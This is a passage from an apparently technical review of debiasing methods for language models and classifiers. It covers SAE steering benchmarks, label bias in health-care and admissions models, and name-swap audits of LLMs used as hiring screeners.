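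Choosing documents for general variety didn't reliably have the same effect as balancing. Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that picks relevant documents whose content differs. It let through slightly fewer of the added documents than balancing did, but when those documents argued the "against" side, the answers still leaned that way, at −0.148. Documents can differ in wording and argument while all taking the same side. As with training data, balancing corrects only the attribute someone chose to balance.

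The method uses a classifier, trained on labelled documents, to decide which side each document takes. In roughly a quarter to a third of the questions, the classifier had misclassified at least one of the five documents chosen, though the combined defence still left little lean in those cases. When no documents had been added, the combined defence improved the answers' coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale and barely changed their accuracy.

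Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also leaned less with the combined defence, but the effects of the instruction and the balancing weren't measured separately for these models. Yang and colleagues also chose only questions with serious arguments on both sides. For a question with a well-established answer, two documents for and two against would introduce a bias.

### Why prompting wins when the aim is to add a concept

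One well-known benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the hiring results. *AXBENCH* compared ways of steering a model, which means making its answers include a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

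A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0.

In the benchmark's second test, a method must detect whether a text contains the concept. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

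| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and SAEs were among the worst. The last two rows show that SAEs detected concepts poorly partly because their features were badly described. Choosing features with labelled examples raised their detection score to 0.917 but didn't improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

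In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With several forums' tags, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal.

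The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from the original list of concepts. The new concepts were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. The comparison between SAEs and prompting is stronger evidence because both used the new concepts. SAEs scored nearly as high as prompting on whether the concept appears, so much of the remaining difference comes from damage to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

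Neither result shows which method is best at removing a confound. On the benchmark, an answer without the concept gets no credit, whereas a method that removes gender succeeds if the output stays the same when gender changes and the model can still perform its task. Prompting a model to include a concept also differs from prompting it to ignore one. A model can easily follow the instruction "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge", and a reader can check the result. To follow "Ignore the applicant's gender", the model has to avoid using information that is already in its activations, and it may be unable to detect whether it has done so.

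The edits also differ, in that the benchmark's direction method adds a constant vector, which strengthens the concept in every answer, while affine editing removes the difference between groups. This is why prompting can beat editing in one experiment and lose to it in the other. The detection results are more relevant to removal, because one has to find a direction before erasing it. In detection, the simple difference between averages did as well as any method.

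The benchmark also starts with a named concept, so it doesn't test whether inspecting SAE features can expose a confound that nobody had named. SHIFT has so far only matched word deletion at removing a confound.

### Eight methods on two classification tasks

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, compares methods for people who can retrain a classifier. It first looks for the confounds automatically:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short computer test, such as whether the second sentence contains "never" or "not".
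2. A program runs these tests on the data and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate samples.
3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes.
4. The patterns that pass then define the groups for debiasing.

The third step showed that a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean a model uses it. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the ten patterns that reached this step, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest correlation had no confirmed effect on either model, but the researchers had only 27 usable examples to test it with.

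They then applied eight debiasing methods to two tasks. The first was the sentence-pair task, tested on HANS, the challenge set of pairs that share many words. The second was detecting toxic online comments, where the confound is the mention of a group such as Muslims or gay people. The table gives the results for five set-ups with BERT. For the comments, it gives accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of label and group mentioned.

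| Method | Sentence pairs (HANS) | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts, with reweighting | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| SCER, which penalises use of the confound's direction | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | no useful gain | 71.8% |
| LEACE | no useful gain | 65.4% |

The best method on one task was among the worst on the other. The researchers attribute this to a limit of last-layer retraining, which can only reweight what the earlier layers provide. That may be enough to reduce the influence of words that name a group, but not to separate out patterns of shared words and negation that are spread through the whole model. The results on HANS also varied a lot between training runs, and the best method had a standard deviation of about four points.

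LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs by about 15 points. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that deleting word overlap, a feature the task needs, damages a model.

The automatic search worked surprisingly well on the comments. Without labels for the groups mentioned, the patterns it found led to about the same worst-group accuracy as earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. But it found words for only six of the eight labelled identities. It missed "male" and "female", so someone worried about gender would have been wrong to rely on it here. It also can't find a confound that no simple test can express, such as a writing style.

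Debiasing the comment classifier also involved a trade-off between groups. The product of experts had lower worst-group accuracy with the automatically found patterns (66.0%) than with a list of words that often appear in toxic comments (69.3%). The classifier was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones, so a website using it would remove fewer harmless comments and leave up more abuse.

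### Removing features that were not causing the predictions

The same researchers tested what happens when someone debiases a model without checking whether it uses the supposed confound. They trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their search found groups of words, such as "terrible" and "superb", that were strongly correlated with the label. But when they edited these words out while keeping each review's overall opinion, the predictions changed by only 0.67 percentage points on average. None of the eight patterns they could test had a significant effect.

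They then debiased the model on those patterns anyway:

| Method | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.9% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
| SCER | 92.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| LEACE | 72.2% | 79.9% | 62.8% |

Seven of the eight methods changed accuracy on IMDB by no more than half a point, while the eighth, LEACE, lowered it by about 20 points. On most of the other test sets, those seven methods did not improve accuracy.

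The editing test measured whether a prediction depends on particular words when the rest of the review still expresses the same opinion. It usually doesn't, because a bad review contains many signs that it is bad. Erasing the same features with LEACE did so much damage because LEACE removes everything in the activations that is linearly correlated with those words. That includes most of what distinguishes a bad review from a good one, which in this case was the intended signal and not a confound.

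The experiment used one model and one training run, so the exact figures could change. Still, the 20-point loss fits the proof by He and colleagues that fully erasing a signal associated with the label also damages the label. Reweighting is safer for someone who isn't sure that a feature is a confound, because it leaves the feature in place, and running an editing test first would be safer still.

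### What each method needs

None of these studies tested feature deletion, erasure, instructions and data balancing all on the same task, and *UNMASK* shows that a ranking from one task may not hold on another. Developers will often lack the access they need to use most of these methods.

| Method | Must someone name the confound first? | Access to the model | Extra data | How it typically fails |
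|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting SAE features | No, but someone must recognise it among the features | Activations | General text to train the SAE | The signal is spread over many features |
| Erasing a direction | Yes | Activations | Examples labelled for the confound, possibly from another task | It also removes part of the intended signal |
| Instruction to ignore the confound | Yes | None | None | It stops working when the context changes, or overcorrects |
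| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Fine-tuning | None | The behaviour returns with similar prompts |
| Reweighting, subsampling or group DRO | Yes | Training | Labels for the confound, and examples in every group | A group is empty or tiny |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | Final layer | A small balanced set | The earlier layers have lost or entangled the intended signal |
| Swapping words | Yes | Training | A list of word pairs | Clues outside the list keep their correlation with the label |
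| Redaction | Yes | None | A word list or a name detector | Other details reveal the same thing |
| Balancing retrieved documents | Yes | None, but control of the search | Documents labelled by the side they take | One side is missing or misclassified |

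## When the labels themselves are biased

All of these methods assume the training labels are correct. That is reasonable for the biographies, since people rarely misstate whether they are nurses or professors. But an employer who wants a model to pick good employees has no list of which past applicants were good, only records of whom the company hired and how managers rated them. If those judgements were unfair to women, a model that predicts them accurately will be unfair too. A systematic gap between the recorded label and the quantity it is supposed to record is called label bias.

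### Why a gold standard is often missing

A gold standard is data whose labels people accept as correct. Sometimes none exists because nobody can define the target precisely. For example, a good employee might be one who sells the most, stays the longest or helps colleagues, and these measures can rank the same people differently.

Even a well-defined outcome may be known only for people whom someone selected. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for decisions on small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. It could check whether any of these borrowers had defaulted if a model would have refused them, but if the model would have approved someone an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no outcome to check.

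Suppose the model would approve 500 applicants, including 80 whom the officers refused. If 42 of the other 420 defaulted, the default rate under the model would be between 8.4% (42/500), if none of the 80 would have defaulted, and 24.4% (122/500), if all of them would have. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two approval policies can narrow this range but not reduce it to a single figure.

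Another problem with training on such records is that the model estimates how likely an outcome is among people the experts selected, which can differ from how likely it is among everyone (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). For example, loan officers might approve people with poor credit only if they make a convincing case in an interview. Most of these borrowers repay, so a model trained only on credit histories can learn that poor credit doesn't raise the risk of default. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the problem is worse when the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data.

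The 2018 paper proposes training the model on the experts' decisions where the experts are very confident and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. This gives the model some information about people whom experts always reject. But if the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn it as if it were correct.

Universities have the same difficulty. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, studied 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy but had grades for only the 2,159 people who attended. They estimated the missing grades from the applications. They acknowledge that their results could be wrong if the people who enrolled differ from the other applicants in ways the applications don't show.

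In other cases, an organisation records a substitute that is easier to measure, such as arrests instead of crimes.

### Health-care spending as a substitute for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

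Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same healthcare costs. But the Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8 for White patients.

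The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

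Removing race as a confound would not have solved this. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so a paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no bias. Giving Black patients more weight in training would only have made the model fit their low costs more closely.

What did help was changing the label. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

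| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is a defensible measure of who would benefit from extra care, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Human review made much less difference. Doctors could consider patients' records before enrolling them, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

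The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. This bias could be fixed because the hospital's records contained a better measure. But a count of chronic conditions is still a substitute for health itself. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the real gap could be larger.

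Comparing labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method its developers used on a sample of 1,024 patients to pick the least biased of these outcomes. But AEquity can only choose among labels that somebody has already recorded.

### Why extra information can make a model worse

When no better label exists, developers can still choose what information to give the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to include everything can fail when the labels are biased. That advice is based on the idea that a model can ignore information that doesn't help.

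Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a substitute for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there make arrests for a larger share of crimes. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested for any future crime. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore correctly predict more arrests for that person, but wrongly suggest that they will commit more crime.

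The general rule is to leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is associated with the recorded label and the true quantity in opposite directions. The association with the label can be calculated, but the association with the true quantity usually can't, because nobody has recorded that quantity. Applying the rule therefore depends on someone's understanding of how the labels came about.

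Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict the same biased label, cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. However many places the programme had, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

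### How much bias a model inherits

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked out how much of the bias in a set of labels passes into a model. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored the applicants from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

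The researchers treated these scores as correct and added a bias of known size. They raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average, varying b from 0 to 2.5. When b = 1, a man scores on average 2 points higher than a woman whom the officers had scored equally.

They converted the documents into text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise their content. They then trained a linear model to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 of these numbers and some other data, leaving out the applicant's stated gender. To test the model for bias, they used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and organisations such as fraternities. They measured the bias as the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the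 female ones.

If the error in the labels depends only on gender, then

bias = baseline + 2b × g

The baseline is the bias the model would have if it had learned from the correct scores. The term g measures how strongly the embeddings encode gender. It is the average rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the male version replaces the female one. It would be 0 if the embeddings contained no trace of gender and 1 if every version made the applicant's gender certain.

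The formula follows from what the best possible predictor does with a biased label. With b = 1, it predicts the true score, subtracts 1, and adds twice the probability that the applicant is a man. If that probability is 0.05 for the female version of an application and 0.96 for the male version, the adjustments are −0.90 and +0.92, a difference of 1.82 points.

Isley and colleagues estimated g at 0.91 and the baseline at −0.64. For b = 1, the inherited bias is therefore

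−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18 points

in favour of men. The bias they measured in the trained models broadly followed this line as b increased. When they used the models to admit the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the average original score of the admitted class fell too, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

The formula also predicts that at b = 0.35 the two terms almost exactly cancel, so a paired test would find no bias even though the labels favour men by an average of 0.7 points.

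The open embedding model mxbai-embed-large gave a g of only 0.67, so at b = 1 it would pass on 1.34 points of the gap instead of 1.82. Real prejudice may not fit the formula, which assumes the error is the same, on average, for all applicants of one gender. An officer who undervalues women only if they apply from engineering would break that assumption.

### Bias from correct labels

The negative baseline means that a model trained on the officers' original scores favoured women. The officers themselves may not have. Isley and colleagues show that a model can acquire such a bias from correct labels if it lacks a relevant feature correlated with gender.

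Suppose the officers give 2 points for public service, which 60% of the women and 30% of the men have done. If the embeddings fail to capture public service, women will score 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 points higher on average than men whose embeddings are otherwise the same. The model can reduce its error by adding 0.6 points to the predicted score of anyone it identifies as a woman. Changing an applicant's pronouns from "she" to "he" then lowers the predicted score by 0.6 points, even though the officers never considered gender.

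For a linear model, the researchers give the general formula

bias = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₚaₚ

where s is how much a feature changes, on average, when one replaces the female version of an application with the male one, and a is the weight the model gives that feature. A pronoun changes a great deal, so it causes bias as soon as it has any weight, whether that weight comes from prejudiced labels or from a gap in the model's information.

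Two results support this explanation for the baseline. The baseline almost disappeared when the researchers gave the model detailed information about applicants' records. Among applicants with similar records, men's original scores were 0.17 points higher than women's (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41), so there was no sign that officers had favoured women. But the baseline is a rough estimate, with a reported margin of ±0.56, so the effect needing explanation may be small.

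### Amazon's recruiting tool

Isley and colleagues apply this result to the best-known case of a biased hiring model. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

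The system penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to particular terms, but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

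The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the models copied that preference. Isley and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have lacked data on some feature that mattered for the job and was more common among men, so the word "women's" became a sign that an applicant lacked it. Dastin's report makes this plausible, because the models clearly lacked much of the information a recruiter would want. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as knowing various programming languages, and they often recommended unqualified people.

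We can't tell from the published facts which explanation is right, and both could be. Deleting the word "women's" doesn't fix the problem under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the past decisions were prejudiced, Amazon needed better labels, and giving the models more information could have made the bias worse. If the models lacked relevant information, adding it would have helped.

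### Five ways to limit the damage

Isley and colleagues compared five ways to stop a model from learning the bias they had added.

They first tried erasing gender from the embeddings. If the erasure is complete, none of the model's inputs depend on gender, so its decisions can't either, and women must make up the same share of those admitted as of the applicants. This is unfair if one group is better qualified. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 200 places, and the best 200 applicants are 120 women and 80 men. Complete erasure would on average admit 100 of each, so at least 20 of those women would lose their places to less qualified men. In the experiment, the researchers removed only the correlation between gender and each number in the embeddings. The resulting models still showed moderate bias and admitted weaker classes than the best method did.

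Redaction replaced signs of gender with neutral wording before the text reached the embedding model. A model could still predict the applicant's gender from the redacted text with an AUC (area under the curve) of 81.3%, meaning it rated a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 81.3% of the time. With the original embeddings, the AUC was 99.6%.

Redaction, like hiding names, always passes the paired test, but the model can still learn the bias from the remaining clues. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that a typical woman's redacted application came from a man, and a 70% chance for a typical man's. With b = 1, the earlier formula gives an adjustment of −0.4 for her and +0.4 for him, which leaves her 0.8 points behind him.

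The researchers also tried averaging, in which the model scores the male and female versions of each application and combines the two:

final score = w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

with w between 0 and 1. This too is certain to pass the paired test. But it removes the baseline along with the added bias, and the baseline was partly making up for missing information. In the public service example, women as a group had earned their 0.6 points, and averaging takes that advantage away. Averaging did better than most of the other corrections, but it admitted far fewer women than the best method, and a much less academically prepared class.

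For the last two approaches, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write 396 criteria. Fourteen describe the essays, 8 the résumé, 39 the letters and 335 the transcripts. They include the grade in microeconomics, the clarity of the writing and the strength of a recommendation. A language model, GPT-5 mini, scored every application on each criterion, and a linear model learned how to weight the scores. One approach combined the criteria with the embeddings, and the other left the embeddings out.

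| Approach | AUC for predicting gender | Bias in the paired test as b grows |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, uncorrected | 99.6% | grows |
| Embeddings with gender erased | not reported | moderate |
| Embeddings of redacted text | 81.3% | none, by design |
| Average of male and female versions | not reported | none, by design |
| Embeddings and criteria together | not reported | grows |
| Criteria without embeddings | 61.7% | almost none |

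At every level of b, the criteria without the embeddings admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. That class also did well on past grades and test scores, though not always best. Adding the embeddings made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory predicts. The embeddings mostly added information about gender, which helps predict only the bias.

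The bias stayed near zero even when the researchers kept only a random tenth of the model's features, so the success didn't depend on a few particular criteria, but the admitted class was weaker. The findings also held for other kinds of model and for a bias in favour of White applicants, though the researchers couldn't measure the racial bias directly because they hadn't made the paired versions needed to do so.

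### Whether the original scores were correct

The comparison assumes the officers' original scores are correct. If the officers were unfair to some applicants, the experiment treats that unfairness as a difference in merit and rates a method higher for reproducing it.

This premise also favours the criteria. The researchers started from the guide that officers used to assign the scores, and when an early model disagreed sharply with the officers, they looked for what the criteria had missed. The criteria therefore list what the officers reward, which is also what the experiment treats as the truth. The added bias depended only on gender, which the criteria leave out. Given all this, it would have been surprising if the criteria had performed worse. The experiment shows that the criteria can keep out a prejudice based on something they omit, but not whether the criteria themselves are fair.

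Admissions scores may measure more than merit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. Officers could often recognise AI-written essays, which the institution had banned, so part of the penalty may be deserved. But officers would also give lower ratings to applicants they wrongly suspected, and a model trained on those ratings would learn them as correct.

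Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may contain bias, and repeated the experiment with a label that is harder to dispute. They used the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024, and added bias by raising men's grades and lowering women's by up to 1 grade point on average. The model based on criteria again selected students with better real grades than the model based on embeddings did, and the share of women it selected changed much less as the bias grew. This is the strongest evidence that the result doesn't depend on the officers' opinions. But grades exist only for students whom the officers admitted and who chose to enrol, and they don't measure the leadership or commitment to public service that such a programme also looks for.

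### Bias in how the criteria are weighted

Leaving gender off the list doesn't stop biased labels from distorting the weights of the factors on it. If officers undervalued women, and women did more public service, a model would learn to give public service too little weight. Applicants with the same record would get the same score, but the scoring would still put women at a disadvantage.

The researchers tested a bias of this kind by raising the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. They also removed the criteria-based model's usual restraint on the weights for these three subjects, so it could weight them as heavily as the data supported. The model still showed almost no bias in the paired test and admitted more women than the embedding-based model did. But the subjects were on its list of criteria, so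 it could reward them directly. As the advantage grew, the original scores of the class it admitted fell, eventually below those of the class selected using embeddings.

Isley and colleagues also give other, more practical limits. Writing the criteria took a great deal of time and expertise, and the study covers only one programme. Because the method leaves out group membership, it can't use it where it is relevant, as in estimating some medical risks, or where an institution wants to correct for past discrimination. The method also relies on a language model to score applications consistently. When the researchers swapped the applicant's gender, most scores hardly changed, but some shifted detectably. The researchers didn't repeat the scoring with a different language model.

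The distorted weights are the hardest of these problems to notice in practice. Isley and colleagues had kept the scores from before they added the bias, so they could see that the admitted class was getting worse. A university whose own officers overvalued economics degrees would have only the biased scores to check the model against, and the model's predictions would match them.

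## Testing for bias without an unbiased reference

Such a university could still detect some of its model's errors without knowing which applicants deserved a place, by submitting the same application twice under different names. If a name has no bearing on merit, both versions deserve the same decision, so when the decisions differ, at least one must be wrong. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested language models.

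### From actors to résumés

Many early tests for hiring discrimination in the United States sent a White applicant and a Black or Hispanic one to interview for the same job, after matching them on details such as height, dialect and dress and training them to behave alike. Critics doubted that this could remove every other difference between two people. The applicants also knew the purpose of the study, so they could help to produce the result they expected. A few British researchers had instead sent small numbers of written applications.

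Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used written applications on a much larger scale, answering more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They assigned the names on the résumés at random. To choose the names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for ones that were far more common among either Black or White babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of a person with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognise them as distinctively Black names, even though they were in the birth records.

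Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with Black names had to send about 15. Better credentials raised callbacks by 30% for White names and by much less for Black names.

Random assignment lets researchers identify a cause. In ordinary employment data, two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer, who knows more about them. The experiment randomly assigned Black and White names to the same résumés, so only the names can explain a difference in employers' responses that is larger than chance would produce.

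An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so field experiments send similar résumés and compare averages. Researchers can give a language model the same résumé under each name, with no memory of the first reading. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes studies that swapped names in hundreds of thousands of employment prompts.

### What a gap between pairs shows

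For a yes-or-no decision, the result of a paired test is

gap = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White name gets a "yes", and c is the number in which only the Black name does. Pairs with the same answer cancel out. The gap is the average effect of swapping these names, in these documents, under this prompt.

A name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race, so a difference in outcomes between names is not quite the effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether callbacks for each name depended on how educated the mothers who chose it tended to be, and found little relationship. This is some evidence that employers in Boston and Chicago were not responding to class, but a language model may have learned different associations with the names.

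The gap also doesn't show which answer was right. If a model accepts 50% of applicants under one kind of name and 46% under another, the first rate may be too high, the second too low, or both may be wrong. Even a gap of zero doesn't show that the decisions are right, because a model that rejects everyone also has a gap of zero.

### Fourteen models as recruiters

The largest recent field experiment provides a human benchmark. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. After adjusting for other details of the applications, they estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points.

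*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) adapted this experiment for 14 language models. The study used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of profiles for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. The model had to decide on a phone interview by answering only "yes" or "no". A second test, on 13 of the models, compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

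The table shows eight of the models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female ones. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of Black–White pairs in which the two names got different answers.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
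| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | 7.4% | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

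The only model from 2023 favoured White and male names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no clear gap. Seven of the nine results remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women and two had no clear gap.

The reversal matches Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, in which the gaps also favoured Black and female candidates. The evidence for a difference between generations is weaker, because only one model represents 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back as the techniques matured. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The study also didn't test any training method.

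Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds a human gap of 1.6 points. The 1.6-point figure seems to come from a regression in which it applies to only one type of applicant, and it isn't the main result of the field experiment. GPT-3.5 was about as biased as the employers when compared with the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues report.

Even this comparison depends on how one expresses the gap. The employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 2.1 percentage points means that applicants with White names got 9% more contacts. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so a similar gap made little difference to the chance of acceptance. But it made applicants with Black names roughly 25% more likely to be rejected.

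The fourth column shows why a gap near zero doesn't mean that a model ignores names. GPT-5.4 mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs. The White name won 871 of these and the Black name 904, so they almost cancelled out. Gemma 4 has a significant gap but changed its answer less than a third as often. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

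Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. Gemma 4 scores (161 − 1)² / 547, or about 47, and GPT-5.4 mini scores (33 − 1)² / 1,775, or about 0.6. The test looks for a consistent preference for one group, so it can't detect a model whose reactions to individual names favor each group about equally often. Some of the changed answers may also be noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even on its most predictable setting.

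The prompt and the response format also affect how much bias a test finds. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured grew when their prompts described the employer, so small gaps on short profiles don't guarantee small gaps in real use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage that varied only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking applicants changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' demographics did.

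### Cues other than the name

Real résumés reveal more than a name does. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues completed each of 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. For example, one administrator was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager" when presented as a woman, and as a "technical" professional and "technical lead" when presented as a man.

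Five models, most of them now old, estimated a salary for each version, acting as either an ordinary or a senior recruiter. For every model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by $756 to $2,715 a year (0.98% to 2.82%).

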